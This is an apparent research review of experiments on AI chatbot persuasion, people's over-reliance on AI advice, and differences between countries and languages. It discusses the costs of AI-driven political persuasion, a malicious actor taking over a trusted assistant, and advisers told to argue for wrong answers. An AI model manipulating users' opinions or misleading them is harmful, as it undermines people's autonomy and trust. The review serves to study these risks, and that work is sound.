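The actions were easy. Participants could sign inside the study straight after the conversation, so they didn't have to remember the cause the next day and look for the website. The donations in the comparison with expert persuaders were similarly small, as participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7. The canvassers' firm had previously raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, out of money the donors already thought of as their own. When participants received another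 £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### What real campaigns achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether contact from a campaign changes which candidate real American voters choose. The average effect was zero. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

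If that were also true of chatbots, the cost per persuaded voter would be infinite, however little each conversation cost. But people's choice of candidate in a general election is hard to change, because most voters know which party they prefer and both sides are campaigning. Few people have a settled opinion on college fees for immigrants or on the rules for mother pigs. Another field experiment, in Miami, found that doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people. An experiment in which a chatbot changes opinions on an obscure policy is more like the Miami experiment than a presidential race. Chatbots have also changed voters' preferences between candidates, though in surveys.

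Kalla and Broockman found two rare circumstances in which campaign contact did persuade voters. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, a campaign contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, although the effect later faded. Most AI persuasion experiments resemble the second case, because they measure opinions within minutes, usually with no election near and no opponent replying.

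The first exception gives more support to worries about AI. In a summary of the same research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, used early field experiments to identify persuadable voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than choosing people by polls, experience and intuition. A campaign can therefore win over some voters even when the average effect is zero. A chatbot that can hold thousands of conversations at once would make this search cheaper, provided that enough people answer it.

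Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. A campaign could test whether these conversations change opinions by dividing its list of phone numbers at random, sending the AI's messages to one half, and later surveying both halves under another name. The comparison would have to include everyone on the list, even those who deleted the first message unread. If 3% of people replied and the conversation moved them by 10 points, the average effect would be 0.3 points. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 218,000 people would have to complete the later survey for a conventional test to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

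In the Meta trials, a partial field test of this kind, Chen and colleagues recruited people in a real setting and measured how many would talk, but not how the conversations affected their opinions.

### Chatbots that people already use

All these discounts apply to a campaign that has to find an audience for one conversation. But many people already consult a chatbot regularly and start those conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form something like a relationship with them. If so, an experiment that pays people for a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot could understate the danger.

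The cost figures support this concern. Nearly all of the $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation went on recruitment. Anyone who controlled a chatbot with existing users would pay only the 5 cents for running the model. With a lasting effect of 5 points, that is $1 per persuaded person, or about $7 if only 14% of the effect survives outside a survey. A chatbot with an existing audience would then cost the same as adverts at $50 per thousand views. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* identifies the risk that a malicious actor might take over a system that people already rely on for political information.

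Repetition could also offset fading. Suppose that each monthly conversation with a chatbot moves someone by 1 point and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The total then levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. But fading seems to slow down over time. At a constant 40% a month, practically nothing would be left after ten months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained in the long follow-up. If retention follows a smooth curve through 40% at one month and 14% at ten, a year of monthly conversations would add up to a little over 3 points.

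That calculation assumes that the twelfth conversation persuades as well as the first, which is doubtful. People run out of doubts for the chatbot to answer, or get tired of the subject. Many participants in the 2026 comparison had several conversations, but within each study these were on different issues, so they don't show whether repeated conversations on the same issue become less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

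An everyday assistant also isn't instructed to argue for one side. A user who asks it about the flight tax will probably get arguments for and against, and the 9.4 points from a model told to persuade is a poor estimate of the effect of such an answer. On the other hand, a person who is used to accepting an assistant's advice on recipes and tax returns, sometimes including wrong advice, may be less guarded than a survey participant who has just read a consent form. Hedrih suggests a bias in the other direction, since an AI may seem more neutral in a scientific study than in ordinary life.

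A test of long-term influence would need regular users instead of new recruits. Researchers could randomly give some of them a version of their usual assistant that leans slightly one way on a few obscure issues. After several months, they could ask both groups about those issues in a survey with no visible connection to the chatbot. Participants would have to consent in advance to some manipulation of this kind, and those who agreed might be less wary of chatbots than those who refused.

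## Trust and reliance in experiments and in daily use

People who use a chatbot every day mostly ask it for information and practical help, such as what a rash might be or why a spreadsheet won't add up. Acting on a wrong answer is a greater risk for them than having their politics changed. Experiments on reliance are designed to measure how often people act on wrong answers.

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's suggestion, and then keeps or changes the answer. Following a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) measures over-reliance as the share of wrong final answers on the questions the AI got wrong, and under-reliance as the share of wrong final answers on those it got right.

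Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on six and wrong on four. Anna rates her trust in the AI at 6 out of 7. She ends up agreeing with five of its right suggestions and one of its wrong ones, so her over-reliance is 25%, her under-reliance is 17%, and she gets eight questions right. Ben rates his trust at 3 but agrees with all six right suggestions and three of the wrong ones. His over-reliance is 75%, his under-reliance is zero, and he gets seven right. Anyone going by the trust ratings would worry about Anna. (Opinions and petition signatures came apart in a similar way in the political experiments.)

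Ben's 75% may also overstate his over-reliance. If he had already answered two of those three questions wrongly before he saw the suggestions, the AI misled him only once. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes over-reliance as accepting advice when one's own judgement would have done better, and only that one case fits the description. Johnson therefore also reports a stricter measure, which counts only the questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

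Daily use differs from these experiments in many ways. Participants often face an invented problem on an unfamiliar subject, with little at stake. The researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, its advice may appear whether or not participants want it, and the session usually ends within an hour.

### Predicting the AI instead of deciding

In many early studies of AI explanations, participants predicted what the AI would decide instead of making a decision themselves. This is called a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision it was supposed to represent.

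Both tasks used the same 24 pictures of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether a simulated AI would judge a meal's share of fat to be above a certain level. In the other task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

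In the proxy task, 58% of people put more trust in the AI that showed similar meals. In the realistic task, where people made the decision themselves, 65% put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they answered only 48% of questions correctly with the ingredient list, compared with 63% with similar meals. A designer who relied on the trust ratings from the realistic task would have chosen the explanation that made errors harder to catch.

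Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But they compared the tasks across separate experiments that paid different amounts ($2 and $5), so the task may not be the only reason the preference reversed. The "actual" task also used pictures of food, not meals that participants were going to eat.

Researchers still invent tasks, partly because real ones need experts and cost more. Johnson had participants diagnose a fictional bone disease in creatures made of blocks. This lets the researcher control the difficulty and ensures that nobody starts with expertise, but it also makes the task unlike most real diagnosis.

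### Small stakes

Johnson tested whether people use AI advice more carefully when more depends on it. Half of the participants heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The rest heard that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but only by being more accurate. The second group took longer over each decision but relied more on the AI when it was wrong. By the stricter measure, participants who started with the right answer kept it despite wrong advice in a median of 42% of cases with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance.

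The experiment is weak evidence that high stakes make over-reliance worse. Only 52 people remained in the analysis, and the two groups rated the task as equally important, so the story about a deadly disease may not have made the task feel much more important.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their chatbot almost always got wrong, though stronger models often got them right. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

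Later experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. One experiment, with 843 people, reminded them of the stakes before every question. There, the money reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. Among people with access to AI, it raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16% and the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%. But people with the same money at stake and no AI declined to answer 41% of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but none of their three tests supported this.

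Cautious participants in the film quiz could avoid the chatbot or decline to answer, whereas Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis with the AI's suggestion in front of them. The film quiz is also much larger and deserves more weight. It suggests that stakes make people somewhat more careful but leave most of their reliance in place. That may not hold for serious decisions, since quiz participants could lose at most 60 cents.

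### Advice that nobody asked for

Search engines now often show an AI summary above the results, and many experiments also make advice hard to avoid. In their last experiment, with 853 people, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the chatbot's answer automatically instead of on request. Without money at stake, people declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right, compared with 2% and 11% when they had to ask for advice. These results come from separate experiments, so the small differences may have other causes.

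The choice probably mattered little because people who had to ask for advice did so for nearly every question. They may have asked so often because of the setting, since someone taking a quiz with a chatbot one click away has nothing else to do and no reason not to click. At home, people choose which questions are worth taking to a chatbot, and no version of this experiment allowed for that.

### Assistants that are always wrong

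The simulated AI was wrong on 25% of the meals in Buçinca and colleagues' study and on 30% of the cases in Johnson's. An experiment with one fixed error rate can't show whether people would notice a worse assistant and stop listening to it. Jones, Wong and colleagues varied the error rate from zero to 100% in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded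 them. The researchers told only some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Told the correct answers? | Won over by an AI that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 203 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | as above | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
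| 4 | 140 Prolific members | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who learned the correct answers relied less on an assistant with a bad record. Without that feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the third assigned feedback at random and confirmed the pattern. (A further 217 students in that experiment saw only a one-line hint from the AI, which persuaded far fewer of them.)

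The percentages depend heavily on the choice of the last question. In the first two experiments, participants had been unsure about that question and would have switched about 40% of the time by guessing, so the assistant caused only part of the 61% switch rate seen after it had made four straight errors. In the third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the question that each participant had been most confidently right about. Only about 3% would have switched by guessing, so the 48% switch rate is more worrying.

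Stated trust again differed from behaviour. In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its advice on the last question. In the second, people noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes, but they didn't rely on it any more than on the others.

Earlier experiments with human advisers had found that people could sometimes recognise a bad adviser without being told the answers. Jones and colleagues expected the same result but didn't find it. Their design may partly explain this. They chose questions so that each participant was confidently wrong about roughly half of the first four. In everyday life, people are probably right about most of the things they feel sure of, so they can recognise a bad chatbot when it contradicts them on those. The assistants had also been told to mislead, whereas most chatbot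 errors are unintentional and may come with less skilful arguments.

Daily use resembles the condition with feedback for some questions but not others. A programmer finds out within seconds that suggested code doesn't run, while someone who asks about a diet or a contract may never find out that the advice was bad. All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from psychology students at one American university, and nobody in the four experiments earned more for being right.

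### Laypeople, patients and doctors

Participants in reliance experiments often know little about the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments to estimate how much difference knowledge might make. By their estimate, the assistant would persuade about 82% of people who were 50% confident in a correct first answer to abandon it, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Self-rated expertise made no detectable difference, although only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". Experiments on unfamiliar subjects may therefore exaggerate over-reliance among people who know the subject well, though people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

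In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of patients, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models, and later had other language models play the participants.

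| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

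The transcripts show two points at which the models' knowledge failed to reach participants' answers. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of the conversations, down from 95% when they had the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of these. Second, participants failed to include correct suggestions in their answers. This looks like under-reliance, but only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants had no good way to tell which.

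Simulated users were a poor substitute for people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they chose the right action either every time or never. How well they named conditions had no detectable relationship to how well real people did on the same cases. Bean and colleagues conclude that safety tests need human participants. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* notes that one of the researchers had support from Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the gap between real and simulated users is still large enough to take seriously.

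The participants were paid £2.25 to play patients. They had only a written description of their symptoms, so they couldn't check, as a real patient could, whether the pain got worse when they lay down. Real patients are also frightened, which might make them describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly. The trial is good evidence that a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people will do with it. It is weaker evidence that real patients would do better without a chatbot, especially one newer than the 2024 models tested.

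Doctors don't necessarily do much better. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no more accurately with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors using it. The X-ray system needed no description from the radiologists, so an incomplete account of the symptoms can't explain their results. They probably rejected some good advice, accepted some bad advice, or both. These studies and the British trial used different cases and systems, so comparing them can't show whether a doctor would gain more than a patient from the same chatbot.

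### Four weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

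The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. It did not measure whether people followed wrong advice, so how reliance on advice changes over weeks of use remains an open question.

Some participants in the month-long trial used the chatbot much more than others. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes. People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less in touch with others. Those who trusted it more were also more dependent on it.

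These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more. The link between longer use and declining social contact was also modest, with a correlation of −0.217, which means time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

The reported advantage of voice over text is less secure than the study's random assignment suggests. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent after the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. But the assigned mode affected that time, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Comparing people who used the chatbot for equally long therefore compares different kinds of people in each group, which undoes some of the balance that random assignment created.

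Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month, but they also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch and that only 39% finished. Those who completed a month of daily tasks for $100 may be more conscientious than most users, or may have liked the chatbot more.

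### Conversation logs

Phang and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the trial, compared that trial with records of ordinary ChatGPT use. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, such as a user seeking support, without anyone reading them. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for up to three months and received 4,076 survey replies.

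Logs can capture rare behaviour that a trial would miss. Most heavy users almost never had emotional conversations, but for a few, these made up more than half of the total. Even if 1% of the public used a chatbot this way, the four-week trial would have had only about one such person in each of its nine conditions. The logs also support the trial's finding that heavier users had more emotional conversations.

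In logs of ordinary use, most of the emotional signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, voice users showed no clear excess of these signs, and text conversations were more emotional on several measures. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional conversations choose voice, which would explain the pattern in the logs even if voice itself does not make conversations more emotional.

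Nearly 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and everyone had to use their assigned mode. The trial therefore estimates the effect of voice on people who mostly wouldn't have chosen it, and the effect may differ for people who would. To study that group, researchers could ask participants which mode they prefer and then randomly assign a mode to those who prefer voice.

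OpenAI's logs also didn't include users' gender or previous experience with AI, and the analysis covered only English conversations. The classifiers make mistakes, and outside researchers can't check them against the private conversations. When a user became more emotional over time, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement.

Logs are even less useful for studying reliance on advice. They show what the chatbot recommended, but usually not whether the user followed the advice or whether it was right. Researchers also couldn't easily use them to confirm the main problem in the medical trial, that participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues knew which symptoms were missing because they had written the cases themselves, but logs of real conversations don't record symptoms that users never mention.

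## Differences between countries and languages

OpenAI's study of its conversation logs covered only English, and most experiments on persuasion and reliance have taken place in Britain or the United States. Partly in response to criticism of WEIRD samples, researchers have started running the same AI experiments in several countries. Results may differ between countries for at least four reasons: people may respond differently to the same treatment, the model may be worse in the local language, the translated questions may mean something slightly different, and panel members may be less representative of the population in one country than in another.

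### Different outcomes without different effects

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on manipulation, one on each of three topics (public policy, investments and food supplements) in Britain, the United States and India. In each, they recorded whether participants came to hold their original view more strongly, whether they switched sides, whether they agreed in principle to act (by signing a petition or consulting an adviser, for example), and whether they gave up or staked part of their bonus. Indian participants differed from British or American participants by a statistically significant margin in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only five of 12. The researchers conclude that findings on manipulation from one country don't necessarily hold in another.

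They may well be right, but these comparisons don't show it. The tests combined everyone in a country, including the third of participants who read a set of cards and never talked to the AI. Suppose that 50% of Indians sign a petition after reading the cards and 56% after talking to the AI, while in Britain the figures are 25% and 31%. The AI raises signing by 6 points in both countries, but the combined rates are 54% and 29%, a 25-point difference that has nothing to do with AI. Combined rates can also be the same when the AI's effects differ. If the AI raises signing from 30% to 39% in one country and from 34% to 37% in another, both have a combined rate of 36%.

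Starting opinions also affect these outcomes. To count as holding a view more strongly, a participant had to move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of a 100-point scale. Someone who started at 60 had to reach 80, while someone who started at 90 had to reach only 95. If Indians and Britons began with different opinions, the same 10-point shift would produce different rates of strengthened views.

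On policy and health, Indian participants were also less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign up for things and give up money. This is hard to explain if Indians are simply easier to manipulate. If they were more willing to agree to requests, with or without AI, that would explain why they signed up and gave up money more often.

The materials differed as well. Each country had its own three policies, and Indian participants chose between Indian investment funds. The bonus in the policy experiment was $3, £3 or ₹180. In the investment task, Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all" of their stake, while the others read that they could lose half, although the payout table set the loss at half for everyone. The supplement task allows a better comparison because the appendix lists the same supplements for all three countries. India still differed in all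 eight supplement comparisons, so local materials can't be the whole explanation. But Indian participants might have given different answers even if nobody had talked to an AI.

Knowing the AI's effect in each country would settle the matter, but the appendix gives the effect for each subject and not for each country. Akbulut and colleagues plan to release their data, so others may be able to calculate it, though the answer could still be unclear. Across the three countries, about 34% of people who read the policy cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with about 40% of those who talked to the AI. With roughly 1,000 Indians and 1,200 Britons in that experiment, the AI's effect would have to differ between the two countries by about 12 percentage points, twice the average effect, for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

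### Significant in one country and not in another

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Participants rated it on a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike). Ratings averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

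These ratings are also levels, and people in some countries may just be more willing to choose the top of a scale. The ratings may not mean much in any country. Three-quarters of participants rated the chatbot as conscious when asked, but fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness when describing in their own words what had seemed human about it.

The second study was an experiment. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries and gave each person one of four versions of a chatbot. One version had humanlike design features, such as a human name, emojis and varying response times. Another had a warm manner and asked friendly follow-up questions. The third had both, and the fourth had neither. A national habit of giving high ratings would cancel out when the groups are compared. A translated scale that stretches people's answers would still be a problem, because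 it would also stretch the difference between the groups.

Participants rated the version with both as more humanlike than the plainest one, by 0.39 points on the five-point scale, and sent it more messages. But they didn't trust it more. The experimenters measured trust with a game in which participants could send the chatbot up to 100 points. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the chatbot then decided how many to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to both versions. The combined sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects on trust.

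The country results are much less certain. The fully humanlike version seemed significantly more human to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not to people in Egypt, India and Japan. This is weak evidence that the design works in some countries and not in others, because each estimate rests on only about 100 people per version. The standard error is therefore about 0.14 standard deviations, and an estimated effect is significant only if it is at least about 0.28. If the estimates were 0.35 in Brazil and 0.15 in Japan, for example, only Brazil's would be significant, but chance could easily explain the difference of 0.20 between them, since its standard error is also 0.20.

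Three significant results out of six is about what we should expect if the design worked equally well everywhere. The average effect on the humanlike rating is about 0.32 standard deviations. If that were the true effect in every country, each country would have about a 63% chance of a significant result, and three or fewer of the six would be significant about 40% of the time.

The results for trust look more like a real difference because they point in opposite directions. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with humanlike features but a plain, factual manner lowered it. If the same version had significantly raised trust in one country and significantly lowered it in the other, a direct test would also find a difference, but the researchers don't say which version raised trust in Brazil. They also estimated 108 effects by country (six outcomes,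 six countries, and three versions compared with the plainest), and about five of these would be significant by chance even if no version had any effect. The Japanese participants were also less keen to use the chatbot again or to see it as a friend. This makes a chance result somewhat less likely, but the same people answered all three questions, so the three results aren't independent.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these country analyses exploratory and warn against drawing definitive conclusions from them, but in their abstract they describe the effects more boldly as "culturally contingent". The evidence so far supports the more modest claim that humanlike design doesn't raise trust much on average but may do so in some countries.

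A direct test needs far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two countries' effects, researchers would need about 780 people in each treatment and control group, or more than 3,100 in all. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) comes closer to this size than the ten-country study. Its experiment compared three ways of correcting false captions on genuine photographs (a set of links, a written explanation and a chatbot) with a control group. It had about 1,500 participants in the United States, 1,560 in India and 1,220 in Singapore, randomly divided among the four conditions within each country. A comparison of the chatbot's effect in India and the United States could detect a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations, roughly half the 0.56 detectable with 100 people per group.

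### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between countries when they tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' elections in 2025. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, many shifts were as large as 10 points. Polskie Radio reports that the Canadian effect was almost three times the American one.

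These are effects of the conversation, unlike the combined rates in the DeepMind study, but they don't show that Canadians and Poles are easier to persuade. David Rand, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that American voters already knew both candidates well and had heard most of the arguments, whereas a Canadian campaign starts only shortly before the vote. When the researchers stopped the Canadian chatbot from using facts and figures, its effect fell by more than half, which fits the idea that people respond to information that is new to them.

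Better evidence for Rand's explanation comes from within the United States. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. Changing the subject within one country therefore made about as much difference as changing the country. A good further test would use little-known candidates in an American state election. If a chatbot moved voters there by 10 points, nationality would explain little of the difference between countries.

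Timing could matter too, since the Canadian and Polish experiments took place months after the American one. But the effect went in the same direction in all three countries, and *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release on the study, reports that in each country it was strongest among people who initially opposed the candidate. That pattern is more likely to hold in a fourth country than any particular effect size.

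### The same people in two languages

When a study compares countries, both the people and the language change. To separate the two, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual people on Prolific for *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* and tested each of them in two languages. The experiment extended earlier work such as *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used only English and only participants in the United States.

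Participants saw hard geography questions, each with the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages. When the AI sounded certain, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

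Testing the same people in two languages helps separate the effect of language from differences between groups. The French figure is 12 points below the English one, but the English figure is an average over all three bilingual groups. The French speakers interpreted expressions of confidence in about the same way in both languages, so much of the gap seems to come from who they were rather than from the French language. Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, even when it sounded unsure. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers discount phrases like "I think" because they hear them so often.

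The danger also depends on how often the model is wrong when it sounds certain. Rathi and colleagues measured this with a multiple-choice exam and multiplied the two rates to estimate the risk that someone relies on a confident wrong answer. For GPT-4o the results were:

| Language | People rely on a confident answer | Confident answer is wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
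| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese is 1.57 times the risk in English. The model's extra errors contribute more to this increase (a factor of 1.32) than people's greater reliance on confident answers (a factor of 1.19). In German, people rely on confident answers slightly less than in English, so all of the extra risk comes from the model. An experiment that compared only the number of bad decisions in Germany and Britain might have led researchers to think that Germans were more gullible.

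Some of the model's apparent weakness could come from the test. The researchers translated the exam into French and German with Google Translate, and a badly translated question is harder for any model. The multiplication also combines errors measured on exam questions with reliance measured on geography questions. The gap between languages also varies by model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 59% on the exam in English and 23% in German, while GPT-4o scored 81% and 78%. All these models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current models handle each language.

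Bilingual participants are also unusual. Everyone in the experiment reported advanced skill in both languages, and Japanese people who speak advanced English and use Prolific may have more experience with AI than most people in Japan. The design gives a good estimate of how changing the language affects these people, but a less certain estimate for people who speak only Japanese.

### Panels outside rich countries

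American researchers have compared Mechanical Turk and Prolific with surveys of random national samples. Such comparisons are much scarcer for panels in poorer countries. Akbulut and colleagues recruited their Indian participants on crowd-working platforms, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used an international panel company. Neither paper compares its Indian participants with a random sample of Indians.

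Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call their samples "nationally representative", but 100 people per country could match the population on only a few traits, such as age and sex. The Indian survey was in Hindi, the first language of fewer than half of Indians, and the Nigerian one was in English, so people who couldn't read those languages couldn't take part. Quality checks narrowed the samples further. In the experiment with 2,400 participants, the researchers excluded another 1,212 people, most of them for failing attention checks. Like screens for automated answers, these checks may remove some people from groups that panels already lack.

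The gap between panel results and national averages is likely to be wider in poorer countries, where a smaller share of people have the internet connection, confidence in reading and typing, and means of receiving payment that joining a panel requires. Suppose that people who could join make up 85% of adults in one country and 40% in another, and that in both countries a chatbot moves them by 8 points and everyone else by 3. Both panels would show an effect of 8 points, but the national averages would be 7.25 and 5. The panel would therefore overstate the effect by 0.75 points in the first country and by 3 points in the second.

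Excluding people without internet access matters more for some target populations than for others. These people don't use chatbots, so a study of current users can leave them out, but a study meant to support claims about the electorate needs to include them, especially if campaigns start reaching people through AI voice calls.

Small panels are also more vulnerable to fraud. A hundred fraudulent accounts would make up 0.2% of a panel of 50,000 but 20% of a panel of 500. Rathi and colleagues found that bot submissions were especially common in the group recruited to judge Mandarin answers, because Prolific has few Mandarin speakers. They made participants in this group write out a sentence in Chinese characters by hand.

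Africa and Latin America are still barely represented. Across their two studies, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues included 100 people each in Nigeria and Mexico, and 500 each in Egypt and Brazil. A useful first step in one of these countries would be to compare AI use among members of a local panel with answers from an existing face-to-face national survey.

### A design that separates the causes

Suppose that a chatbot arguing for a flight tax moves a British panel by 8 points in English and an Indian panel by 14 points in Hindi. To find out why, researchers could recruit Indians who speak both languages and choose at random the language of the chat and, separately, the language of the questions about the tax. They could also take the Hindi version to randomly chosen households and lend people a phone for the conversation. Every group would need its own control conversation. The results might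 look like this:

| Participants | Chat | Questions | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British panel | English | English | 8 |
| Bilingual members of an Indian panel | English | English | 9 |
| Bilingual members of an Indian panel | Hindi | English | 7 |
| Bilingual members of an Indian panel | Hindi | Hindi | 12 |
| All Hindi speakers on the Indian panel | Hindi | Hindi | 14 |
| Hindi speakers in random households | Hindi | Hindi | 8 |

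In this invented case, translating the questions adds 5 points, holding the chat in Hindi subtracts 2, and recruiting from a panel instead of households adds 6. Bilingual Indians and Britons who do everything in English differ by only 1 point. The household result happens to equal the British one, but if the translated questions inflate it by 5 points too, the chatbot's actual effect on those people is about 3 points.

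The 2-point drop in Hindi could occur because the model argues less well in that language or because people respond differently to arguments in Hindi. To test this, researchers could give another group replies that the model writes in English and a good translator translates into Hindi. If those replies persuade people more than the ones the model writes directly in Hindi, the quality of the model's Hindi is the more likely cause.

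The remaining difference between Britons and Indians would reflect everything else that differs between the two countries, such as how much people have already heard about flight taxes. Researchers should therefore test several issues, including some that are equally unfamiliar in both countries. They should also measure an outcome that depends less on the wording of a scale, such as signing a petition, and use household samples in Britain as well.

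This would be expensive. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 2,200 people in each treatment and control group, or 8,700 for a single comparison, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two effects. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited almost nine times that total for their 2025 study in Britain alone. To compare languages with fewer people, researchers could have each bilingual participant discuss one issue in English and another in Hindi, provided they randomly assign which issue goes with which language.

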